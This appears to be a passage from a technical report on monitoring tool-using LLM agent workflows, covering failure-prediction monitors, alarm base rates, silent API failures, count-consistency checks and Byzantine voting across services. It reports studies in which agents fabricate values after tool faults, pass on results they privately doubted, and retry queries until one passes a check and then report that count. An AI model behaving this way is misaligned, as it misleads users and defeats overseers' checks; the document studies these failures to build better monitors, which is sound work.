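A composer can write such checks itself if its instructions explain what they are for. Under the standard instructions, the checks Codex wrote in new AppWorld programs missed 95% of failures. Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph explaining that the model would be called back only if a check failed. Codex started comparing the answers from separate API calls, and its checks missed none of the failures. Checks written by three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

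### Learning from failed runs as well

An organisation that knows how past runs ended can train a monitor on failed runs as well as healthy ones. Huang, Hu and colleagues did this in *PrefixGuard* (2026), using about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks and 39 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.

PrefixGuard converts each step into a record of the tool, arguments, result and status, and sorts the records into 16 or 32 types of event. It learns these types during training, so they need not match particular tools. A GRU processes the events in order and estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps. For training, every step in the last stretch of a failed run counts as a warning case and every step of a successful run counts as safe, so nobody has to mark where the mistake occurred. PrefixGuard sets the alarm threshold on separate successful runs, with the target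 of flagging no more than 10% of them.

The table gives results for failure within three steps and for failure at any later point. "Lead" is the average share of a failed run that remained at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Detected, H = 3 | False alarms | Lead | Detected, any later point | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 7% | 4% | 66% | 9% | 40% |
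| τ²-bench (customer service) | 99.7% | 12% | 17% | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 9% | 6% | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 10% | 22% | 88% | 11% | 62% |

Huang and colleagues compared PrefixGuard with four older methods. Three of them, DeepLog, LogBERT and a statistical method called PCA, learned only from successful runs. DeepLog and LogBERT caught between 8% and 56% of failures. PCA caught every failure on three of the benchmarks, but with an average lead of only 4% to 8%. The strongest of the four was an LSTM, a type of neural network, which learned from outcomes like PrefixGuard but read only tool names and status codes. PrefixGuard ranked risky moments above safe ones better than all four methods at every horizon tested.

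Every task in the test runs also appeared in the training runs, so PrefixGuard may partly have learned which tasks are hard. Its performance on new tasks and agents is unknown. This matters less for a workflow that does the same job every day, but such a workflow may produce too few failures to learn from. Between 34% and 78% of the benchmark runs failed, but if only 2% of a workflow's runs fail, 1,000 runs provide about 20 examples of failure.

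A GRU does not show why it raised an alarm, so the researchers also built finite automata from the same events. These had between 5 and 32 states on average, depending on the benchmark and horizon, and kept about 91% of the GRU's ranking score. In one phone-support run, the automaton entered a high-risk state at step 13 of 20. The agent had repeated several repairs without changing the phone's network mode, a step included in a successful run of the same task. Engineers can also combine these automata with written rules. The benchmark counted 265 of 359 retail runs as successes, but 21 of those 265 violated at least one of five rules.

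Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata more simply. They label each message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit", and give each activity one state, plus a starting state. They add a transition from one activity to another if the second has followed the first in a recorded run, but usually drop transitions that occurred only once. On twelve public datasets, this method produced automata with 7 to 43 states and took at most 110 milliseconds.

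The automaton estimates the probability of each next activity by counting. Suppose that after 100 flight bookings, the trip workflow called the hotel service 98 times and went straight to the confirmation twice, because the traveller needed no room. The method adds one to each count so that no activity has zero probability. With eight possible activities, the hotel call gets (98 + 1) / (100 + 8) ≈ 0.92, the confirmation gets 0.03 and each of the other six gets 0.01. The surprise of an event is −log₂ of its probability, which is 0.1 for the hotel call, 5.2 for the confirmation and 6.8 for an activity that has never followed a flight booking.

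Checking only whether the automaton accepts a run predicted failure no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), because failed runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones. A classifier trained on known outcomes, using surprise and measurements such as how often the run visited each state, reached an AUROC of 0.94 on τ²-bench's telecom tasks. On SWE-agent, a dataset of programming runs, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.72 for a classifier using run length and activity counts.

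One automaton built from the τ²-bench runs of four models fitted each model's runs perfectly. Failure predictors trained on one model had an average AUROC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on another. This drop is much smaller than the one for Dubey's monitor, probably because the order of tool calls depends mainly on the task and the tools, while wording and timing vary between models.

However, the automaton's state records only the latest activity. If a workflow is refused approval, searches for a hotel and then pays, each transition may have occurred in healthy runs, in which case the automaton accepts the sequence. The hand-written approval automaton would report a violation, because its state records that no approval has arrived.

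### Comparing a monitor with chance

A monitor that withholds answers will always reduce the number of wrong answers users receive, even if it picks which ones to withhold at random. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested for this effect using a monitor with fixed rules. It withheld an answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

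With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 186 answers on 475 tasks whose correct results Gurram could compute. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong. But it got 70% of all the tasks wrong, so a random 186 would have included about 130 wrong ones. Part of the shortfall may be due to variation between the two runs. When a language model judged the answers on 600 tasks instead, the monitor did slightly better than chance, leaving 32.0% of tasks with wrong answers compared with 35.7% for random withholding.

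The rule about numbers often fired on list numbering and parts of dates. Neither rule could catch a valid but wrong argument, such as the wrong city. When Gurram inserted such arguments, the tool-error rule fired on 3.2% of runs, compared with 3.5% without them. The other models in the monitor test were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and Hermes 3 8B. All are small or old, so the result is weak evidence about monitors for current models, but any monitor is worth comparing with chance.

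Cho and colleagues' monitor based on the automaton flagged failing SWE-agent runs after about a third of each run, with an F1 score of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, as they also report, because 84.3% of the runs failed. Their features still rank failing runs somewhat better than chance at that stage, with an AUROC of 0.66.

Run length is another simple baseline. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared 596 failed customer-service runs by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, with 64 successful ones. Counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.72. A detector that compared the model's internal activity with that in successful runs reached 0.79, but only an organisation that runs the model itself can use this detector. In a fixed workflow, healthy and faulty runs may have the same number of steps, in which case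 length could not distinguish them.

### What an alarm should trigger

Even a monitor that beats chance can be wrong most of the time if failures are rare. Suppose 2% of trips fail, and the monitor has the rates that Dubey measured, 54% detection and 17% false alarms. In 10,000 runs:

- 200 runs fail, and the monitor flags 0.54 × 200 = 108 of them
- 9,800 runs are healthy, and the monitor flags 0.17 × 9,800 = 1,666 of them

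Only 108 of the 1,774 alarms, or about 6%, are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.1%. The recomputed total comes much closer to this goal, since about a third of its alarms would be correct even if its true false-alarm rate were 2.4%.

Naagarajan and Streif found the same effect with their detector. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a quarter of its alarms were correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% were correct if 1% failed. High scores on balanced test sets, where half of the runs are faulty, don't show this problem. For example, *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94 on such sets. A monitor that detects 90% of faulty runs and raises false alarms on 10% of healthy runs would have an F1 score of 0.90 on a balanced set, but if 2% of runs failed, only about 16% of its alarms would be correct.

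If each alarm cancelled a trip, the monitor in the example would cancel about 15 healthy trips for every faulty one. Sending every alarm to a person would be safer, but at five minutes each, the 1,774 alarms would take 148 hours to review, or about 82 minutes for each failure found. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using the scores to rank runs for review, so that people can start with the most suspicious runs and stop when they run out of time.

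An alarm can also trigger a second automatic check, such as looking up the booking. If that check caught 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the healthy ones, about 97 faulty and 83 healthy runs would remain for a person to review. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Dubey found that a language model acting as judge missed different kinds of failure than the monitor did, so it might serve as the second check.

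Stopping a run automatically makes more sense when failure is common and stopping does little harm. *Learn then Bet* (2026) tested a monitor that could stop a coding agent using Ministral 3 8B, a small model. The monitor stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded, but it saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. A failed coding attempt can be thrown away, but stopping a trip workflow halfway may leave the user with a paid flight and no hotel.

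Alarms from several runs are much stronger evidence than a single alarm. In 20 healthy runs, the monitor in the example raises 3.4 false alarms on average, and the probability of nine or more is about 0.3%. If a service has broken and all 20 runs are failing, the probability of nine or more alarms is about 85%. These figures assume that the alarms are independent and that the batch was chosen in advance. A burst of alarms could still come from a harmless model update, since Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after a change of model. The operator should therefore check some of the flagged runs against the services' own records before deciding whether to repair the workflow or refit the monitor.

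## Testing whether a service's answer is right

A run can make the right calls in the right order and resemble earlier healthy runs, yet still end with a false answer because a service returned one. To catch this, the monitor has to test the service's answer.

### Why a reply that reports success is the hard case

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent four queries to a commercial service that finds people by job level and company size. When they asked for "vp" at companies of "51,200" employees (the service's way of writing 51 to 200), the service found 28,417 people. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of "vp", it found none. When they wrote the size as "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as when they left the size out. All four replies reported success. A caller might be suspicious of the zero, but 160,884 looks plausible even though most of those records fall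 outside the requested range.

Agents notice explicit errors much more often than wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models attempted 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call went wrong partway through. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a renamed parameter, or returned an altered value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but only 58.8% of those with an altered value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion.

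Reasoning models detected problems less often than ordinary models from the same families, by 9.3 percentage points. All six models are now old, and another model judged detection from the agent's text, so an agent that detected a problem but didn't mention it counted as a miss. Altered values had little effect on the final state of the simulated environment. It matched the final state of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. But a monitor that checks only the final state would miss a wrong value that the agent only reads, because, as Kraishan points out, such a value changes what the agent tells the user and not the environment.

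In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied how a tool reported a failure but never let it return a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's reply did not support or invented a reason for giving none. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, gave no dishonest answers when the tool's reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but "[REDACTED]" replaced the value, 45.3% of its answers were dishonest.

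### Silent failures in real services

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs and found that 11 failed silently at least once. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. In the worst case, the chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, a count 691 times too large. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for this returned a short page, without an error, when asked for more records than they allow. The caller made the first mistake each time, but a composer working from slightly wrong documentation would make the same mistakes.

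A machine-readable list of permitted values can prevent many of these failures. Li and colleagues made deliberate mistakes in 71 parameters of services from 27 vendors. When the service's machine-readable description defined the permitted values or format, all 111 mistakes produced errors. When only the prose defined them, 44 of 61 mistakes failed silently. However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them on, so the result shows the value of checking requests rather than a difference in honesty between vendors. The researchers are also affiliated with the company that runs Monid. Such checks are often impossible, because only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public API descriptions had any constraint that a program could check.

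Testing the service cannot reveal every silent failure. Li and colleagues asked models for certified pre-owned cars, but the documentation mentioned only "used or new", and the models sent "used" in all 23 attempts. The service correctly returned used cars. To detect the mistake in the call, a monitor has to compare it with the user's request.

Information can also disappear between the service and the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 biological databases and similar resources in ToolUniverse, a platform that gives agents access to scientific tools. A wrapper, a small piece of connecting code, turns each resource's API into tools. A model read the documentation and proposed possible failures, an agent ran queries to trigger them, and two of the researchers checked the results by hand. They confirmed 91 silent failures in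 198 test cases, 52 of them in the APIs and 25 in the wrappers. The most common problem was missing data. For example, ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper dropped that field.

The researchers tested places where they already suspected a problem, so the 91 failures do not mean that 46% of calls fail. The audit is more useful for deciding where to check. Comparing the wrapper's output with the raw API reply would have exposed the missing ClinVar field, but it cannot find information that the API itself leaves out.

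### How partial data becomes a wrong answer

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks in RetryRealistic, an environment with real files and databases and a local web server. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs, and counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

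| Fault | Fabricated | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
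| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

The rate for replies that really were incomplete is probably higher than 38.3%, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the partial-data fault was applied, it changed nothing, for example because the reply had only one row to begin with. The fabrication rate also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of all faulted runs and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in 25.9%. But even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

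In a second experiment, Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the reply was responsible by interfering with the same call in the same task and changing only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a message that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and 0% with the unavailability message, but the difference was small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% and 33%).

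Kaynar and colleagues attribute fabrication to what they call silent ingestion, in which agents accept bad data when they first receive it, rather than to confusion after retrying a failing call. When faults were lasting, agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% of runs where they retried three or more times. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because partial data never produces a visible failure, so every run with partial data counts as having at most one retry. Counting repeats of the affected call gives better evidence. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated that call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. So few retries can hardly explain the fabrication in those runs. The other 55 runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps.

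The trip workflow could fail in this way if the hotel service returned only the first half of its rooms. The workflow would choose the cheapest room on the list and report it as the cheapest in the city. A monitor that compares the workflow's answers only with the services' replies, as Kaynar and colleagues' monitor largely does, would probably miss the error.

### Five kinds of check

The table lists the available checks from weakest to strongest, with examples from the hotel search.

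| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The price is a number | Any wrong number |
| Range | The price is above zero and below 2,000 EUR | A price of 600 EUR when the real price is 700 EUR |
| Contract mined from clean replies | The total has the usual relation to the room price | Wrong values that keep the usual relation |
| Relation between several replies | Rooms with free cancellation plus rooms without it equal all rooms | Errors that are consistent across replies |
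| Comparison with an outside source | The hotel's own records show the booking | Errors that both sources share |

The first two checks need only one reply and a hand-written rule. For the third, a program can find the rules itself. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) searches clean replies for fields that are always present, values that repeat an argument of the call, numbers that are always positive, text fields with only a few possible values, dates that always come in the same order, and pairs of numbers with a fixed linear relation. It accepts a rule only if the rule held in every clean reply and there are enough examples. A linear relation, for instance, needs at least four examples with at least three different values.

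Suppose four correct hotel replies give room prices of 200, 300, 400 and 500 EUR and totals of 220, 330, 440 and 550 EUR. The program learns that the total is 1.1 times the price. It will then flag a price of 300 EUR with a total of 380 EUR, but it will miss a false price of 270 EUR with a total of 297 EUR, which fits the same ratio. It will also raise a false alarm on a correct reply from a city with a different hotel tax.

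In tests on ToolMaze, a benchmark of workflows with faulty tools, the mined contracts flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of clean replies. They flagged only about 46% of faults that someone had based on real incidents without seeing the contracts. The contracts caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 changes inside plausible text. The 79.6% rate may therefore partly reflect how well the contracts match the benchmark's faults.

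The last two checks need more calls. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a closing share price of $150 when an independent finance service gives $148.50. Such cross-checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds, so the paper uses them only when the harness has no record of the tool calls. An outside source can be another service, the service's own database, or a different method of calculation.

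Repeating a call is a much weaker test of an answer than using another method. In an example from *When Tools Lie* (2026), a tool returned only 8 as the solution of x² − 11x + 24 = 0. The agent expected two solutions, factored the expression into (x − 3)(x − 8), and found the missing 3. Repeating the call would have helped only if the fault had cleared. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), researchers altered the results that data-analysis agents received but left the source tables correct. An ordinary second attempt worked well if the corruption happened once, but when the corruption was repeated, agents still accepted wrong answers after checking.

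### A relation between several counts

A filtered count can be wrong without breaking any format, range or learned contract. SilentGuard, the system that Dip and colleagues built, tests such a count with two more queries to the same service. Let N be the number of records that the service reports. If every record either meets condition B or does not, then:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a hotel service lists 120 rooms in a city, 30 of which have free cancellation. A monitor asks the service how many rooms it has in total, how many have free cancellation and how many do not, then checks that the last two counts add up to the first. If the service applies the free-cancellation filter, it reports 120, 30 and 90, and the check passes. If it ignores the filter, it reports 120 for all three queries, and the check fails because 120 + 120 is not 120.

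The same check can catch other mistakes. If the service adds one to every count, it reports 31, 91 and 121, but 31 + 91 = 122. If it never reports more than 5, it gives 5 each time, but 5 + 5 = 10. With several conditions, SilentGuard repeats the test for each one, which takes two extra queries per condition. Software testers have used this kind of test, called a metamorphic relation, since the 1990s. It is useful because the tester does not need to know the right answer, only how the answers should be related.

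When the service returns a list instead of a count, SilentGuard checks that every record meets the filter, that no record appears twice, and that the list's length matches the reported total. When a query has only one filter, SilentGuard can repeat the query with a different value for that filter. If the count stays the same, the service probably ignored the filter. This test caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names in the survey.

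If the identity fails, the service must have mishandled at least one of the queries, provided that the data did not change between them and no record has a missing value. If 10 of the 120 rooms have no cancellation policy on record, an honest service may report 30, 80 and 120, which fails the identity. The answer to the user's question may also be right when the identity fails. For example, if the correct answer is 30, a service that ignores the word "not" will still report it, but its three counts will be 30, 30 and 120.

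A passed identity does not prove that the service is honest. If the service also counts rooms with "free cancellation for members", it may report 45, 75 and 120, which add up correctly. A dishonest service can invent consistent numbers. When Dip and colleagues built such a service, the full set of checks caught at most 2.8% of its false counts. No test that uses only the service's own answers can reliably expose a service like this, so the monitor needs an outside source.

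Many services allow some version of these tests. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs, 61 allowed at least one exact check, including all 43 searches and lists. Bookings and payments are harder to check because the workflow cannot send test payments to see whether the totals add up. The workflow can read a booking back afterwards, but Dip and colleagues did not test this.

### Withholding the value

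When a check fails, the harness can warn the agent or withhold the value. Dip and colleagues compared these options on 36 tasks that asked how many of 400 synthetic records met two or three conditions. They introduced six kinds of silent fault, each lasting the whole run. The table gives averages for seven models with public weights.

| What the harness did | Wrong, with a fault | Correct, with a fault | Correct, without a fault |
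|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warned the agent and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The agents had often understood the warning. In tests with an earlier version of the check, their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on clean runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports similar behaviour, in which agents questioned a tool's result in their reasoning and then passed it on without warning the user.

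The harness has to hide a count that fails the check as well as reject it. In another version, the harness accepted only counts that passed but left failed ones visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. About half of these errors came from agents that kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count.

Withholding usually leaves the user without a number. When a fault was present, SilentGuard's agents said that the count could not be determined, or gave none, in 95.8% of runs. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, probably largely because one of the six faults affected only negated queries and so left the requested count correct. If a quarter of all runs had a fault, agents without a guard would answer 90% of tasks and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. With SilentGuard, they would answer 67% and get 3.3% wrong.

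Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs λ, and no answer is worth 0. On runs with a fault, withholding is better if:

2.4 − 1.7λ > 16.4 − 74.0λ

Withholding an answer is worthwhile when λ is above about 0.19, so even when a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Withholding did not reduce accuracy on runs without a fault.

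The 1.7% applies only to faults that the count identity can detect. Dip and colleagues later wrote six new faults and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from faults that left the identity true. They also tried a harness that computed the count another way when the check failed. It recovered many correct counts on the original faults, but on the new ones it returned 49 wrong counts marked as verified.

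On real services, the parameter check mattered more than the count identity. When agents used nine public APIs with one filter misnamed in the documentation, 89.8% of their answers were wrong without a guard and 21.3% were wrong with SilentGuard. The parameter check alone, which rejects any parameter missing from the API's published list, did just as well, with 21.0% wrong. It also let the agents correct the query, so 70.8% of answers were right. The check does not catch a wrong value for a valid parameter. With a wrongly formatted date on iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, every answer was wrong under the parameter check alone. Adding the test that changes the filter's value reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of answers were right.

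### When a warning helps

Panthi and Abdelfattah got much better results with warnings. They tested four DeepSeek and Qwen models on 80 difficult ToolMaze workflows with silent faults. When a reply broke a mined contract, the harness left the reply visible and added a warning that named the broken rule and listed other tools the agent could use. Completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. Other studies tested general instructions instead of warnings about a particular reply.

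| Study | Fault | What the agent received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panthi and Abdelfattah | Value that often broke a mined contract | Warning and a list of other tools | Tasks completed: 10.9% → 28.1% |
| Dip and colleagues | Plausible wrong count on every call | Warning | Wrong answers: 74.0% → 70.1% |
| Dip and colleagues | Plausible wrong count on every call | Warning and a list of other tools | Wrong answers: 74.0% → 37.2% |
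| Kraishan | One altered value | Instruction to check each result | Faults noticed: 60.6% → 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Partial data | Instruction never to invent values | Fabricated answers: 38% → 40% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Error or visibly unusable value | Instruction to state first whether retrieval worked | Dishonest answers: 14.10% → 0.87% |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the agent could do after the warning. ToolMaze often provides a substitute for a faulty tool, and agents switched to one after 48.6% of the warnings. The improvement disappeared when Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools from the warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. In the counting tasks, the faulty catalogue gave the same wrong answer every time. Listing other tools in these tasks reduced wrong answers mainly because more agents said they could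 not determine the count. Only 9.8% of answers were correct.

The two studies also measured different things. A warning can raise the number of completed tasks while many of the remaining answers are still wrong. Warnings helped most when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. In simulated shop tasks, warnings raised one DeepSeek model's completions from 6 to 20 out of 50 when an order had an impossible status. When a payment did not match the price of the items, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the warning.

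The instructions in the last three rows of the table gave the agent no new evidence. The lack of evidence mattered less for Sethi and colleagues, because a value such as "[REDACTED]" is obviously unusable once the model considers whether retrieval worked. An incomplete data table has no such sign, so telling an agent to be honest about it has little effect. Kraishan tested the instruction on only two versions of one model, and notes that a similar reminder had worked in an earlier study, where models judged a single result instead of carrying out a long task.

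Stronger or newer models may need less enforcement. GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers in 89.4% of faulty counting runs without a warning and 11.3% with only a warning, but its accuracy on clean runs fell from 98.6% to 77.8%. Withholding resulted in no wrong answers and 100% accuracy on clean runs. Two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers in more than half of the faulty runs after a warning.

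Withholding a value makes sense only if the check is rarely wrong. SilentGuard estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned contract as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean replies in which the contract held. It withholds a value only if this estimate is at most 1%, so a contract needs at least 98 clean replies. No contract in the ToolMaze tests had more than 52, so SilentGuard only issued warnings there. A workflow that runs thousands of times could reach 98 quickly, but the formula relies on future replies resembling past ones, and they may not after an API update.

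In a fixed workflow, no model reads the warning, so the composer has to write in advance the code that handles a failed check. If the hotel search fails its check, the code can try another service or ask the traveller. It should do this before paying for the flight.

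## Using several services when one may be Byzantine

SilentGuard caught almost none of the false counts from a service that invented consistent numbers, because all its evidence came from that service. A workflow can instead put the same question to several services and compare their answers. How many services it needs depends on what a faulty service might do and whether the services must agree with one another. The comparison works only if the services do not make the same mistakes.

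### What makes a fault Byzantine

Byzantine faults got their name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which deals with components that give conflicting information to different parts of a system. A Byzantine component may do anything, so Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, allow for an adversary that controls all the faulty computers, coordinates them and delays messages between the healthy ones. They assume only that the adversary cannot break the cryptography or delay healthy computers forever.

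A caller can rely on more when a service is not Byzantine. If a hotel service can only crash, every reply that arrives is correct. If it has a bug, some replies are wrong, but its errors are not designed to get past the caller's checks. A nondeterministic service may offer a different room an hour later without being faulty, since both offers are valid. A single reply rarely shows which case applies, because a false price looks the same whether it comes from a bug or deliberate deception. The workflow's designer therefore has to decide whether to treat a service as Byzantine, based on which faults the workflow must withstand.

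### Why agreement takes 3f + 1 replicas

In the problem that Lamport and colleagues pose, a commanding general sends an order to several lieutenants, and some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent. In a computer system, the commander is the component that supplies a value, and the lieutenants are the computers that must all use the same value.

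Three generals, one of them a traitor, cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having received "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 gets the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, so Lieutenant 1 must attack. Lieutenant 1 must therefore attack in the other case too. By the same argument, Lieutenant 2 must obey a "retreat" that comes directly from the commander. So if the commander is the traitor and sends both orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

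With a fourth general, each lieutenant can tell the other two what the commander said and then follow the majority. If Lieutenant 3 is the traitor and the order was "attack", Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have at least two reports of "attack" out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they all end up with the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, reaching agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals.

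If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, three generals are enough to handle one traitor. The lieutenants can show each other the signed orders, and two conflicting orders prove that the commander is the traitor. But this assumes that a lieutenant can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a slow computer looks the same as a silent one, and the algorithm of Castro and Liskov needs 3f + 1 replicas (copies of the service on separate computers) even though it authenticates every message.

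Their later paper, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), explains why. Suppose n replicas store the number of free rooms in a hotel. Because f of them may never answer, an update has to finish once n − f replicas have stored it, and a later query has to finish with n − f replies. These two groups may have only n − 2f replicas in common. The replicas that did not answer may just have been slow, so f of the shared ones may be lying. At least one honest replica must remain:

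n − 3f ≥ 1

For f = 1, three replicas are too few. If A and B store the update and B and C answer the query, only B has taken part in both, and B may be lying. With a fourth replica, D, the overlap can be larger. If A, B and C store the update and B, C and D answer the query, B and C have taken part in both, and at most one of them is lying.

### Why a client needs f + 1 matching replies

The client of such a service accepts a result when f + 1 replicas have sent it. To tolerate one Byzantine replica (f = 1), the service needs four replicas, but the client needs only two matching replies, since at most one can come from the Byzantine replica. The client can use this smaller number because the replicas have already agreed on the order of all requests, so the honest ones give the same result.

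When a workflow asks separate services for a fixed fact, such as the official exchange rate on a past date, three services are enough to tolerate one Byzantine service, because the two honest ones will give the same answer. In general, the workflow needs 2f + 1 services to tolerate f Byzantine ones, and the services do not need to keep a common record. With only two services, the workflow can detect a mismatch but cannot tell which answer is correct.

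Two matching replies show that an honest service gave the answer, which is not quite the same as showing that it is right. In these calculations, an honest service with a bug counts as one of the f faulty ones. Suppose one of three services is dishonest, and the other two are each wrong 10% of the time, independently. If the dishonest service can find out about an honest mistake and repeat it, a wrong answer wins whenever at least one honest service is wrong:

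1 − 0.9² = 0.19

The vote is then wrong 19% of the time, almost twice as often as a single honest service.

### When services make the same mistakes

If none of the services is dishonest, voting can help a great deal. Suppose three services are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. The probability that at least two are wrong is:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A wrong answer therefore wins in at most 2.8% of cases, and less often if the wrong answers differ from each other. If the three services always make the same errors, a wrong answer wins 10% of the time, so the vote is no more reliable than a single service. The same happens if only two services share a source, because they always outvote the third. Partial overlap also makes the vote less reliable. If a shared data feed is wrong 5% of the time, and each service's own errors bring its total to 10%, a wrong answer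 can win in about 5.8% of cases.

Castro and Liskov likewise see little benefit in replication when the replicas' failures are strongly correlated. To make failures independent, they recommend in their 1999 paper that each replica run a different implementation of the service on a different operating system, with a different root password and administrator. Even separate implementations may share bugs. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about their work, notes that developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places.

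An organisation can arrange this kind of diversity for its own servers, but it cannot control how an airline or a hotel runs theirs. It can call rival services instead, but three travel sites may all get their room data from the same wholesaler, and their documentation may not mention it. The composer can also introduce an error that affects every service. If it misreads the dates in the request and asks all three sites about the wrong night, their answers will agree but be useless. The operator can estimate how much the services' errors overlap by sending them questions with known answers and recording how often they get the same question wrong.

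### Voting on answers that differ

Honest services often give different answers, so the workflow needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. It should first convert currencies, units and date formats to a common form. It can then allow a tolerance when comparing numbers, but a tolerance does not always divide answers into clear groups. If the tolerance is 10 EUR, 590 matches 600 and 600 matches 610, but 590 does not match 610.

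The median avoids this problem. Suppose two honest services report prices of 598 and 602 EUR for the same room, and a Byzantine service reports 100 EUR. The median is 598 EUR. If the Byzantine service reports 5,000 EUR instead, the median is 602 EUR. One false value among three cannot move the median outside the range of the two honest values, but it can move the average to any value. Lamport and colleagues suggest medians for a similar case, in which several computers read a value while it is changing. A workflow that always picks the cheapest offer loses this protection, because it will pick any false price that is lower than the honest ones.

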